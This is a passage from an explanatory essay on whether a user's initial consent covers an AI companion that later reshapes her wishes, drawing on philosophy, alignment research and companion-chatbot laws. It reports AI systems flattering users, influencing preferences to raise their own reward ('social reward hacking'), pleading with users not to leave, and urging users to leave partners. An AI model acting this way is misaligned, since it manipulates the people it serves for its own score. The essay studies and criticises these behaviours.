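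ChatGPT users went through something similar on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o with little warning. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study had valued GPT-4o for its humour and spontaneity. One person described the companion as "lobotomized" by the new safeguards, and another felt mocked for "oversharing". About a third of the discussion in the Reddit community was about reactions to such changes or ways around them. Posts there had been growing slightly more positive before the release, but grew steadily more negative afterwards. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

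A trend in one forum can't show that GPT-5 caused the whole decline. At least one person was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". OpenAI had described GPT-4o's manner as "overly flattering or agreeable", so some people may have bonded with behavior that the company regarded as a fault. Correcting it may have been right, but the people who loved GPT-4o had not agreed to the change.

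The largest disruption came in China in 2026. Before new national rules for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July, several large providers restricted or withdrew the companions that users had created. Among other things, the rules forbid companies to induce emotional dependence. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 89 posts about the disruption on the social network RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies. The study did not try to establish whether the rules required the withdrawals, and some users suspected commercial motives because other companion services continued.

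People responded by saving chat histories, moving their companions to other services, or rebuilding them from old conversations. The results often disappointed them. One person found that the rebuilt companion no longer knew their shared past and referred to events that had never happened. Another said the companion's changed manner felt like losing a lover again. But some felt their partner had returned, and others said goodbye and moved on.

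Many of the people who posted defended the relationships with the objection from the start of this section, arguing that people may turn to AI because they have no other support and that removing it leaves them with even less. One said that identity checks or reasonable fees would have been acceptable if existing relationships could continue. Users also asked for longer notice, complete copies of their data, and separate treatment of adults and children. People upset enough to post don't represent everyone who lost a companion, but their posts show that a measure meant to protect people from dependence can badly hurt those already dependent.

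A husband may find religion or develop dementia, and either spouse can leave without the other's consent. The risk that a partner will change or leave therefore does not justify a special rule for AI companions. Ruth's companion differs from a spouse because an outside company decides what it will be like tomorrow, often for reasons unconnected with her, and then expects her old agreement to cover the result. She came to trust the advice of a companion with a particular character. If the company replaces the model behind it, her trust is poor evidence that she accepts the new one's influence, even if it has the same name and voice.

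This is the clearest case for asking Ruth again. But the question would be nearly meaningless if her only alternative were losing the companion altogether. Manzini and colleagues argue that developers whose users come to depend on them should take steps to reduce the harm if they discontinue a service. Longer notice, or a period in which the old version stays available, would give Ruth other options.

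Some people already avoid the problem by running an AI on their own computers. Earp and colleagues note that this can give the user full control, and a few of the Chinese users tried it, though it takes equipment and skill that many lack. When someone recommended it on RedNote, one person replied that they didn't own a computer. If Ruth ran her own AI, she might depend on it just as much, and it could still give her bad advice, but no company would earn money from her staying or be able to replace the AI overnight. She would have little more reason to renew her consent than the woman who has been married for 40 years.

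## If the relationship changes what a user wants, which wishes count?

A woman who has been married for 40 years probably wants different things from life than she did on her wedding day, partly because of her husband. He may have taught her to love opera or talked her out of moving to Spain. Few people would say that these wishes are not really her own.

Suppose that by month eight Ruth has sincerely come to prefer the AI to her friends. If the company asks her now whether the AI may steer her away from her friends, it is consulting wishes that the AI helped to form. A company could get permission for almost anything by first making its users want it. But if her first-day wishes always take priority, every later change counts as damage. By that standard, a trainer would have harmed a client who hated exercise when she hired him and now loves it.

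### The young Russian

Some people try to decide in advance which of their wishes will count. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist."

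In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel that she had made her promise to the young man, and that her husband could no longer release her from it. This fits the view Parfit had defended in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), that a person's identity over time consists only of physical and psychological continuity. The psychological connections between an earlier and a later self, such as shared memories and character, can be strong or weak. When they are weak, the earlier self's commitments bind the later self less.

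The company could use this view to defend what the AI does in month eight, by saying that Ruth has changed and that her new wishes should count. But the more she has changed, the less her agreement from month one binds her.

The philosopher Simon Beck replied in *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) that the case is more complicated than Parfit allowed, and that living in Parfit's world might be much harder than he thought. For example, no bank could safely offer a 25-year mortgage if people could get out of their promises by growing into someone different.

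Unlike the Russian, Ruth left no instructions about which of her later wishes to ignore, so her reason for joining is the best clue.

### Sour grapes

Philosophers call preferences that shift to match what a person can get adaptive preferences. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after Aesop's fable about a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used the idea to criticise measures of welfare based on satisfaction. A woman whose family never let her go to school may say she has no wish to read, but that is weak evidence that her life is going well.

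*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies this criticism to AI systems that help create the preferences they then satisfy. A platform may learn which emotional states keep people engaged, or make it psychologically hard to leave. The paper distinguishes satisfying a preference that the platform induced from the flourishing that comes with a commitment a person understands, endorses on reflection and can still revise.

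The choices Ruth had while her preference was forming therefore matter. Suppose she cancelled on her friends three times at the AI's suggestion, they stopped inviting her, and she then decided that she had never liked them much. Like the fox with the grapes, she seems to have decided that she didn't want what she could no longer have, and the AI helped cause the loss. If she still sees her friends every week and prefers the AI anyway, her preference is much harder to dismiss.

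Adaptive preferences can be sensible, as when a runner injures her knee and comes to love swimming. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), by the philosopher Donald Bruckner, argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that we can tell them from the fox's by the person's own appraisal of them. That test is reasonable for the swimmer but less reassuring for Ruth, because the AI may have influenced her appraisal too.

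### When an AI can change the wishes it has to satisfy

Engineers face the same problem when they train an AI to give people what they want. They usually represent a person's wishes as a reward function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score, and train the AI to earn the highest total. This method assumes that the rule stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows the rule to change.

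In their model, the AI's score depends on what happens and on the person's state of mind, θ (theta), which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each of its actions can change the world, θ, or both. The AI can therefore raise its score by giving her more of what she wants or by making her want what it already gives her.

Because the user's wishes change, someone has to decide which ones to use in scoring each step of the relationship. The initial standard scores every step by the wishes she had at the start. The final standard scores every step, even the early ones, by the wishes she has at the end. The moment-by-moment standard, which Carroll and colleagues call "real-time reward", scores each step by the wishes she has at that step.

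This example uses invented numbers for ten of Ruth's evenings. At first she values an evening with her friends at 3 and an evening with the AI at 1. If the AI leaves her alone, she spends all ten evenings with her friends. If it influences her before the first evening, she values her friends at 1 and the AI at 4, and spends all ten evenings with the AI. In the table, R is the score for one evening and a(t) is what she does on evening t.

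| Standard | Total over ten evenings | AI leaves her alone | AI influences her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Sum of R(θ at the start, a(t)) | 30 | 10 |
| Final | Sum of R(θ at the end, a(t)) | 30 | 40 |
| Moment-by-moment | Sum of R(θ on evening t, a(t)) | 30 | 40 |

If the AI leaves Ruth alone, her wishes stay the same, so all three standards give 10 × 3 = 30. If it influences her, the evenings are worth 10 × 4 = 40 by her new wishes but only 10 × 1 = 10 by her old ones. The initial standard therefore rules out the influence, while the other two favor it. Ruth would also be glad of the influence afterwards, because by her new wishes ten evenings with her friends would have been worth only 10.

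The final and moment-by-moment standards can give different results if the influence takes time. Suppose Ruth's wishes change only after six evenings with the AI. The final standard still gives 40, because it rescores those six evenings by her new wishes. The moment-by-moment standard gives 6 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 22, which is less than 30, so the AI should leave her alone. Over 20 evenings, however, the influence scores 6 × 1 + 14 × 4 = 62, compared with 60 for leaving her alone, and the difference grows by a point with every further evening.

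Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this result for simple cases in which a person can have only two sets of wishes and can't return to the first. If the new wishes allow a higher average score in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead by the moment-by-moment standard will always influence her. A company that hopes to keep its subscribers for years is in a similar position. Training the AI to plan only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem. A misleading headline pleases a reader at once, and the publisher loses her trust only later, so an AI trained this way will choose it.

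### Why the first wishes can't always win

The initial standard protects Ruth in this example, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can also trap people. They imagine Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If he approves of his unhealthy thought patterns at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The researchers call this "reward lock-in".

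The standard can also lead someone into a life he will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. An AI that follows his initial wishes will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however miserable he is.

Ruth's numbers could also fit a different story. At first she values an evening alone with a book at 3 and an evening of meeting new people at 1. After months of conversation practice, these values become 1 and 4. The initial standard forbids this change too, even though she signed up for it. Carroll and colleagues give their own example of two cases with the same mathematical structure, where one seems like manipulation and the other like help. So we may not be able to tell from the numbers alone which standard is right.

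They examined five more standards, and each had a serious flaw. An AI could follow the wishes Ruth would have developed without it, but then it could never help her improve on them. It could satisfy her current wishes as long as it never changed how they would naturally develop, but that would rule out the conversation practice. It could look only one step ahead, but so does the system that picks misleading headlines. Its designers could declare one set of wishes correct, but they would then have to justify their choice.

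The last of the five requires unanimity, meaning the AI may act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing by every set of wishes Ruth could come to have. This would stop the AI from luring her away from her friends, because by her first wishes that scores 10 and doing nothing scores 30. It would stop the conversation practice for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

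Their examples are deliberately simple and contain no data from real people, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would. In the examples, the AI also knows exactly what a person wants and how its actions will change her. A real company knows much less, which makes its task harder.

### Giving each self some weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a compromise. He had spent a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood would probably change his values. He argued that someone in this position should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves and choose for them all, using a weighted average of how much each self values a given life.

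Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, extended this to influence by others, such as a government arranging a cafeteria menu so that people choose healthier food. He proposed that such a nudge is legitimate if the person's weighted average favours it both before and after the nudge.

We can apply this to Ruth by treating her score for an evening as her score for the whole way of life. Suppose in month one she gives three quarters of the weight to her present self and one quarter to her later self. Life with the AI then scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75, and life with her friends scores 3. With equal weights, life with the AI still scores only 2.5. Ruth would have to give more than two thirds of the weight to a self who doesn't exist yet for life with the AI to score higher, so the influence fails on most weightings.

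But the result depends on how strong the new wishes are. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone values a life without children at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights as Ruth's, parenthood scores 38, so the government may nudge this person to adopt. By the same arithmetic, if the AI could make Ruth value life with it at 10 instead of 4, that life would score 3.25 in month one and the AI's influence would pass the test. A company could therefore pass the test by influencing people more strongly, which makes the test a poor safeguard against companies.

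Pettigrew lets people give little weight to a later self whose values seem alien to them, so Ruth could protect herself by discounting a later self who prefers software to her friends. However, he acknowledges that many people have never decided how much weight their future selves should get. Ruth probably hasn't, and a company that chose the weights for her could pick the ones that gave the answer it wanted.

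### Asking to be changed

Carroll and colleagues mention that their model has no direct way to represent what a person wants to happen to her own wishes, a limitation that is especially important for consent. Ruth had such a wish on her first day, when she wanted to become someone who enjoys talking to people. That wish separates the two stories with the same numbers, because she asked for help to enjoy company and never asked anyone to make her stop wanting it.

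In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that argues for a position and tries to influence users, making this the most disliked behavior they discussed. Many of them wanted to make their own decisions. Respondents also attached exceptions to some preferences, such as that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A user could likewise, in principle, say at the start which changes she would welcome.

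This approach allows a user to grow without letting the company change her however it likes. It doesn't settle every case. Someone who opened ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet didn't ask to change at all, and many good changes are ones we didn't ask for, such as becoming interested in jazz because a friend loves it. But when the company needs a user's consent to influence her, the fact that she never asked for the change counts against the company.

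### How people rate conversations that may mislead them

Engineers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the final standard, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. They think this training may explain why chatbots flatter people.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave people less in charge of their own lives. Most of their experiments used data from Anthropic's assistant Claude. They distinguished three dangers: the AI might give someone a false picture of reality, take over her judgments about what is right or valuable, or take over decisions that ought to express her values. For example, when some users asked whether their partners were manipulative, the AI called the partners toxic and told the users to leave.

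The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", and a privacy-preserving tool grouped them so that nobody had to read individual chats. When people checked a sample, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of theirs, which is fairly loose agreement on a four-level scale.

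Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

| What the AI could distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rates also rose with signs of attachment to the AI or dependence on it. This fits the worry about Ruth, though the study can't show that attachment caused the difference.

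These figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI wrote, and then felt that "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed case of distorted values, but the method was least likely to detect this kind of harm because a person whose values have shifted may never notice or complain.

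Sharma and colleagues also studied how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted a judgment that wasn't really theirs. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average.

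The gap between these ratings is only suggestive evidence that people change their minds later in the same conversation. The researchers didn't follow anyone over time and could find regret only if someone came back to express it. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Still, the people with false beliefs show why satisfaction is an unreliable measure. By the final standard, an AI has done well if it convinces someone of a conspiracy theory and leaves her delighted. But her approval counts for little, because she gave it without knowing that the theory was false.

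The company could reply that most of these users asked for what they got by typing "what should I do?" or "write this for me". Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't inherently wrong, and that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to do so. But asking for advice about one message isn't asking for a change in one's values. Their results also come from a general assistant, and the rates could be quite different in an app built for romance.

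### What would she endorse on informed reflection?

Many researchers propose counting only influence that a person would endorse if she understood it and thought it over. This would discount approval based on false beliefs while still allowing people to grow.

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) propose "socioaffective alignment", which means fitting an AI to a person's goals while taking account of how the two influence each other within the relationship. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI shapes a user's preferences through social cues to gain a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, at the expense of the user's wellbeing. This can happen even if neither the AI nor the user intends it.

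Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within a single user. An AI can please her now or challenge her for her future benefit. It can help her decide while also shaping what she wants, which makes it hard to say which choices are hers. It can also comfort her when she is lonely while drawing her away from other people. The researchers want systems that help users notice patterns in the relationship that they would reject if they saw them clearly. They concede that it is still hard to distinguish legitimate changes in preference from undue influence.

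A person has to reflect from some set of values, and the choice of values affects the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes controlling how AI changes people's preferences over time, and it defines endorsement by the preferences a person ends up with. It also calls for limits on manipulation, which are necessary because an AI that changed Ruth's preferences enough would always get her endorsement.

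Giving her more time and information wouldn't solve this. Pettigrew discusses a test, from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, of whether people would approve of a nudge afterwards if they had every relevant fact and reasoned perfectly. He describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around 40, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child so much that she is glad of her choice, since waiting would have produced a different child. Her gladness would involve no error of fact or logic, but it is a bad reason not to wait.

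Asking the person on her first day has the opposite weakness. Even if Ruth saw a film of her evenings in month eight, projection bias might make her reject a life she would in fact enjoy. We have more reason to count a change as her own if she would accept it both beforehand and afterwards. The conversation practice passes this test, since she wanted it at the start and would be glad of it later.

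Pettigrew shows that even this can go wrong. Someone may value life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting, they would value parenthood at only 12 and life without children at 8. They prefer parenthood both times, although the change makes their life much worse by their own assessment. So we would need to ask how good Ruth now finds her life as a whole, as well as whether she would go back.

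Nobody can ask a perfectly informed Ruth what she would endorse, so someone has to guess, and the company has an obvious interest in guessing yes. Asking the real Ruth to reflect is more honest. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes how a language model can lead such a conversation and help someone turn vague values into definite preferences.

But if people form their preferences during these conversations, whoever leads the conversations has some influence over those preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. A user will probably answer differently when a companion asks "Do you still enjoy our evenings?" than when a friend asks "Do you miss us?"

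In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) came close to testing informed endorsement directly. For a month, 22 adults chatted with an AI companion called Day, which followed conversational strategies they didn't know about. It sometimes pressed them to go deeper into their feelings and sometimes abruptly changed the subject. The researchers then revealed Day's instructions, its goals and the profiles it had built of the participants. Some felt empowered, but others became disillusioned with Day and felt that someone had been secretly controlling the conversations.

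The study had too few participants to show how common each reaction is, and the researchers had nothing to sell. But participants reached opposite verdicts after the same disclosure, so a company can't assume its users would approve if they knew. It would have to tell them and accept that some will object.

Even sincere and informed approval can come too late to be consent. If a neighbour takes your car without asking and returns it with a full tank, you may be delighted, but he still had no permission when he took it. Similarly, Ruth's approval in month eight can't authorise what the AI did to her in months two to seven, though it is a strong reason to let her keep the AI.

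Her new wishes may also permit the AI to keep influencing her, if she developed them as innocently as the wife came to love opera. But if the AI gave her those wishes by pleading with her and belittling her friends, the company would be using the results of one wrong as permission for another.

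## What do laws and AI developers now require?

Lawmakers can respond to dependence like Ruth's by treating her first agreement as sufficient, requiring the company to give her reminders, requiring it to ask her for a new decision, or forbidding certain conduct whatever she has agreed to. As of December 2026, the American companion laws in force mostly require reminders for adults and reserve limits on emotional influence for minors. China also limits some kinds of emotional influence on adults. None of the laws below requires a company to ask an adult whether she still consents to the relationship.

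### New York and California

New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a company must clearly tell users that they are not communicating with a human. It must do so at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough for this opening notice, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The company must also have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

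Ruth talks to her AI for three hours a day, so she would see the notice once or twice. She has known what it says since she signed up. The law requires this reminder but doesn't restrict what the AI may do with her attachment, so her initial consent otherwise stays as it was.

New York's law may not cover people who use a general assistant such as ChatGPT as a companion. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

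A California law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

But the California law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires less for adults. The company must tell an adult that she is talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Ruth's app is open about being an AI, so she would get no notice. Only users the company knows are minors must get a reminder every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, but pressuring an adult to stay in the conversation doesn't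 violate this law. In effect, the law treats the first agreement as sufficient for an adult who knows she is talking to an AI.

California has since rewritten its rules for minors through Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its new duties start that July. Companies that let children use their chatbots will have to assess the risks before release, undergo independent audits, and turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default. Adults may notice the change too, because a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

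### Other American states

At least nine more states passed companion laws in the first half of 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often they require reminders that the user is talking to an AI. With Hawaii's later law added, the states divide as follows:

| Who gets regular reminders | States |
|---|---|
| All users, every three hours | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
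| Adults every three hours, minors every hour | Connecticut, Washington |
| Minors only, every three hours | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Minors only, every hour, unless a notice is always visible | Hawaii |

Several of these laws are not yet in effect. Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Idaho's and Nebraska's follow on 1 July 2027, according to a list by WashU Law.

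The states go much further for minors. For example, Hawaii's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), in force since 14 July 2026, prohibits companies from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, or letting the AI discourage them from leaving. A minor can't waive these limits on the company's conduct by accepting the terms of service. An adult in Hawaii gets a notice only if she might reasonably think that the AI is human.

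The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested would probably break this law if an AI sent them to a 17-year-old, but not if it sent them to an adult.

Washington will bar techniques that draw minors into an emotional relationship with an AI or prolong one, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Oregon will require companies to prevent their chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

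New York added its own list on 28 October 2026. The Associated Press article *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a dozen features that companies may not use with under-18s from 1 January 2027. They include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or an actual relationship with the child. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, told Levy that some of the categories are vague, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from banned behavior. Lawmakers would face the same difficulty if they extended the list to adults, some of whom want a flattering companion.

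In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how New York and California made their 2025 laws. They conclude that existing law and bargaining with the industry limited how far either state would intervene on behalf of all users. They also argue that such laws assume a rational user who needs only the facts, whereas the risks of companionship build up over the relationship. They propose adding "protective friction", meaning deliberate obstacles that slow a user down, and designs that help correct mistakes.

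General consumer law may protect adults more than the companion laws do. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in violation of consumer laws. If a court found a chatbot's conduct deceptive, the user's acceptance of the terms would not necessarily excuse it.

### Bills about consent and emotional bonds

A North Carolina bill, SB 624, would have come closest to regulating the user's consent itself. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) explains that companies would have to tell users in plain language that the companion is a statistical model that mimics conversation and feels neither love nor lust. Users would then have to give informed consent acknowledging that they understood this. The bill also included a duty of loyalty that would require companies to prevent harmful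 dependence. MultiState doesn't name North Carolina among the states that had passed companion laws by June 2026, so the bill seems not to have become law.

The consent in this bill would have been better than a click accepting unread terms. But it covered what the companion is, which Ruth already understands, and not how dependent she might become. The duty of loyalty would have protected her better, because it would have applied even if she hadn't foreseen her dependence.

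Rhode Island does require consent in one narrow setting. Under a law enacted in June 2026, a patient, or her parent or guardian, must give fully informed consent before an AI companion can assist in her therapy sessions. A licensed professional must still make the treatment decisions, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026). Ruth, who simply downloaded an app, would not be asked for this consent.

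PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* describes a December 2025 bill that would have made it a serious crime to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support or act as a companion. A user's consent would have made no difference, even if they understood the relationship and were happy in it. The Tennessee legislature replaced the ban with a study, due by 31 January 2027.

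A milder bill in Virginia, SB 796, would curb emotional dependence among users of all ages. It passed the state Senate in 2026, and Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists it as carried over to 2027.

### China

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of thinking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and customer service bots are exempt unless they provide that kind of interaction.

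A Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), sets out several duties that protect adults:

- Article 8 forbids a company to pander to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.
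- Article 10 forbids a company to make dependence, or the replacement of social contact, a goal of its service.
- Article 18 requires a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from an AI when the company finds that a user is becoming excessively dependent. It also requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use.
- Article 19 requires an easy way to leave. If a user asks to stop, by typing a keyword for example, the service must stop promptly, and the AI may not keep talking in order to hold her there.

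Articles 8, 10 and 19 limit the company's conduct regardless of what the user has agreed to. Article 12 still requires a service agreement with each user, but that agreement can't authorise an AI companion to plead with the user not to log off. If Ruth lived in China, the AI's advice to skip a visit to her friends might also break Article 8, especially if it were part of a pattern.

Article 18 only requires reminders. The notice to a dependent user tells her that she is talking to an AI, as New York's does. The two-hour reminder doesn't end the conversation. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (law firm Latham & Watkins, 2026) presents the two-hour reminder as a measure for users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules applies it to everyone.

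A company has to look for signs of dependence before it can act on them, which raises the privacy problem that Mahari and Pataranutaporn conceded. The Measures require companies to protect privacy while they identify risks to users, but they don't define excessive dependence or specify how to measure it. A cautious company might therefore interrupt people who are merely fond of their companions, and a company that doesn't want to find dependence could look less carefully.

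The Measures require a company to get a user's separate consent before training its models on sensitive personal information from her conversations, unless another law allows the training. When new technology significantly changes the service, the company must assess its safety and report to the authorities, but it does not have to ask users whether they accept the changed companion. It must normally give them notice before closing the service.

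The authorities can fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for a serious violation or for refusing to correct a problem. The maximum doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health. A large company could easily pay these fines, so the authorities' power to order it to stop the service is probably the stronger deterrent. But closing a service can also hurt the people who depend on it, as happened when companies withdrew services before the Measures took effect.

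### The European Union

European data protection law has the most developed rules on continuing consent. Article 7 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.

The regulation sets no expiry date for consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines that how long consent lasts depends on the context, its original scope and what the person expects. If the use of the data changes considerably, the company needs new consent. The board also recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals as good practice. The CIOMS guidelines for long medical studies are similar, and neither sets a specific interval.

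The regulation also covers something like a penalty for leaving. Its recitals, which explain how to interpret it, state that consent is not freely given if a person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Suppose Ruth lived in Europe and her companion stopped working when she withdrew permission to train the model on her conversations. She could argue that she had never given that permission freely, because she would lose the companion if she withdrew it.

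These rules cover consent to the use of personal data. A company could lawfully hold every message Ruth has sent and still use them to talk her out of an evening with friends. Withdrawing her consent to data use wouldn't directly forbid the AI from pleading with her. Article 7 also applies only where the company relies on consent, and for some uses it can rely on another legal ground, such as needing the data to provide the service she signed up for.

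Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies whatever the user has agreed to, but only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A single plea to stay that delays a user by a minute would be unlikely to meet these conditions, but a companion that gradually cut someone off from all their friends might.

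Article 5 also bans harmfully exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Emotional dependence is not on that list. A lawyer could argue that Ruth's isolation is a social situation, but the wording better fits people who were vulnerable before they started using the product than people who became vulnerable by using it.

The AI Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026. Like California's rule for adults, it has an exception for when this is obvious. Frei and Sparzynski point out that the exception may cover well-known systems such as ChatGPT, and companions that users created themselves.

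The European Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative interfaces and addictive design in consumer products. Its rules could fill some of these gaps for adults, but as of December 2026 they don't bind any company.

### What developers tell their models to do

Some developers have set limits that go further than the American laws do for adults. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting "real-world ties" to its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The section discourages responses that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the AI. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority, so neither a user nor a business building on the model is supposed to be able to switch it off. On paper, the section applies whatever Ruth has agreed to.

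A year later, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that models should serve what people value, and that people's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of it. That is sensible for most requests, but if dependence has produced Ruth's instructions in month eight, they may be a poor guide to what she values.

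Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

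By this standard, Ruth's reason for signing up would matter more than her acceptance of the terms. The standard has the same weaknesses as any appeal to what she would endorse on reflection. But the constitution also has a firmer rule that Claude should not psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, and businesses that build on Claude may not remove that rule.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported testing an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that showed signs of emotional reliance. An automated grader judged that 97% of the new model's responses followed OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who reviewed a smaller set found 42% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o.

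This is good evidence that a company can make its model behave very differently within a few months, but weaker evidence that users became less dependent. OpenAI chose the conversations and wrote the guidelines, and the test measured what the model wrote, not how people fared afterwards. The results are also for a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

Both companies make general assistants. Apps built for companionship have more to lose if users rely on them less, and their public rules tend to concern safety and minors. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. For adults, it introduced a notice after an hour on the app, and ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, but both reminders are voluntary. Luka says Replika should complement human relationships, but De Freitas and colleagues' tests suggest that the app does not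 always do so.

A developer's published rules are also easier to change than a law. OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite theirs at any time, and their user terms don't promise that the model will follow the rules. If a model encouraged a user to drop her friends, she could point out that it had broken its developer's rules, but she would probably need consumer law or another statute to hold the company to them.

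## How could an AI system check consent again, and would it work?

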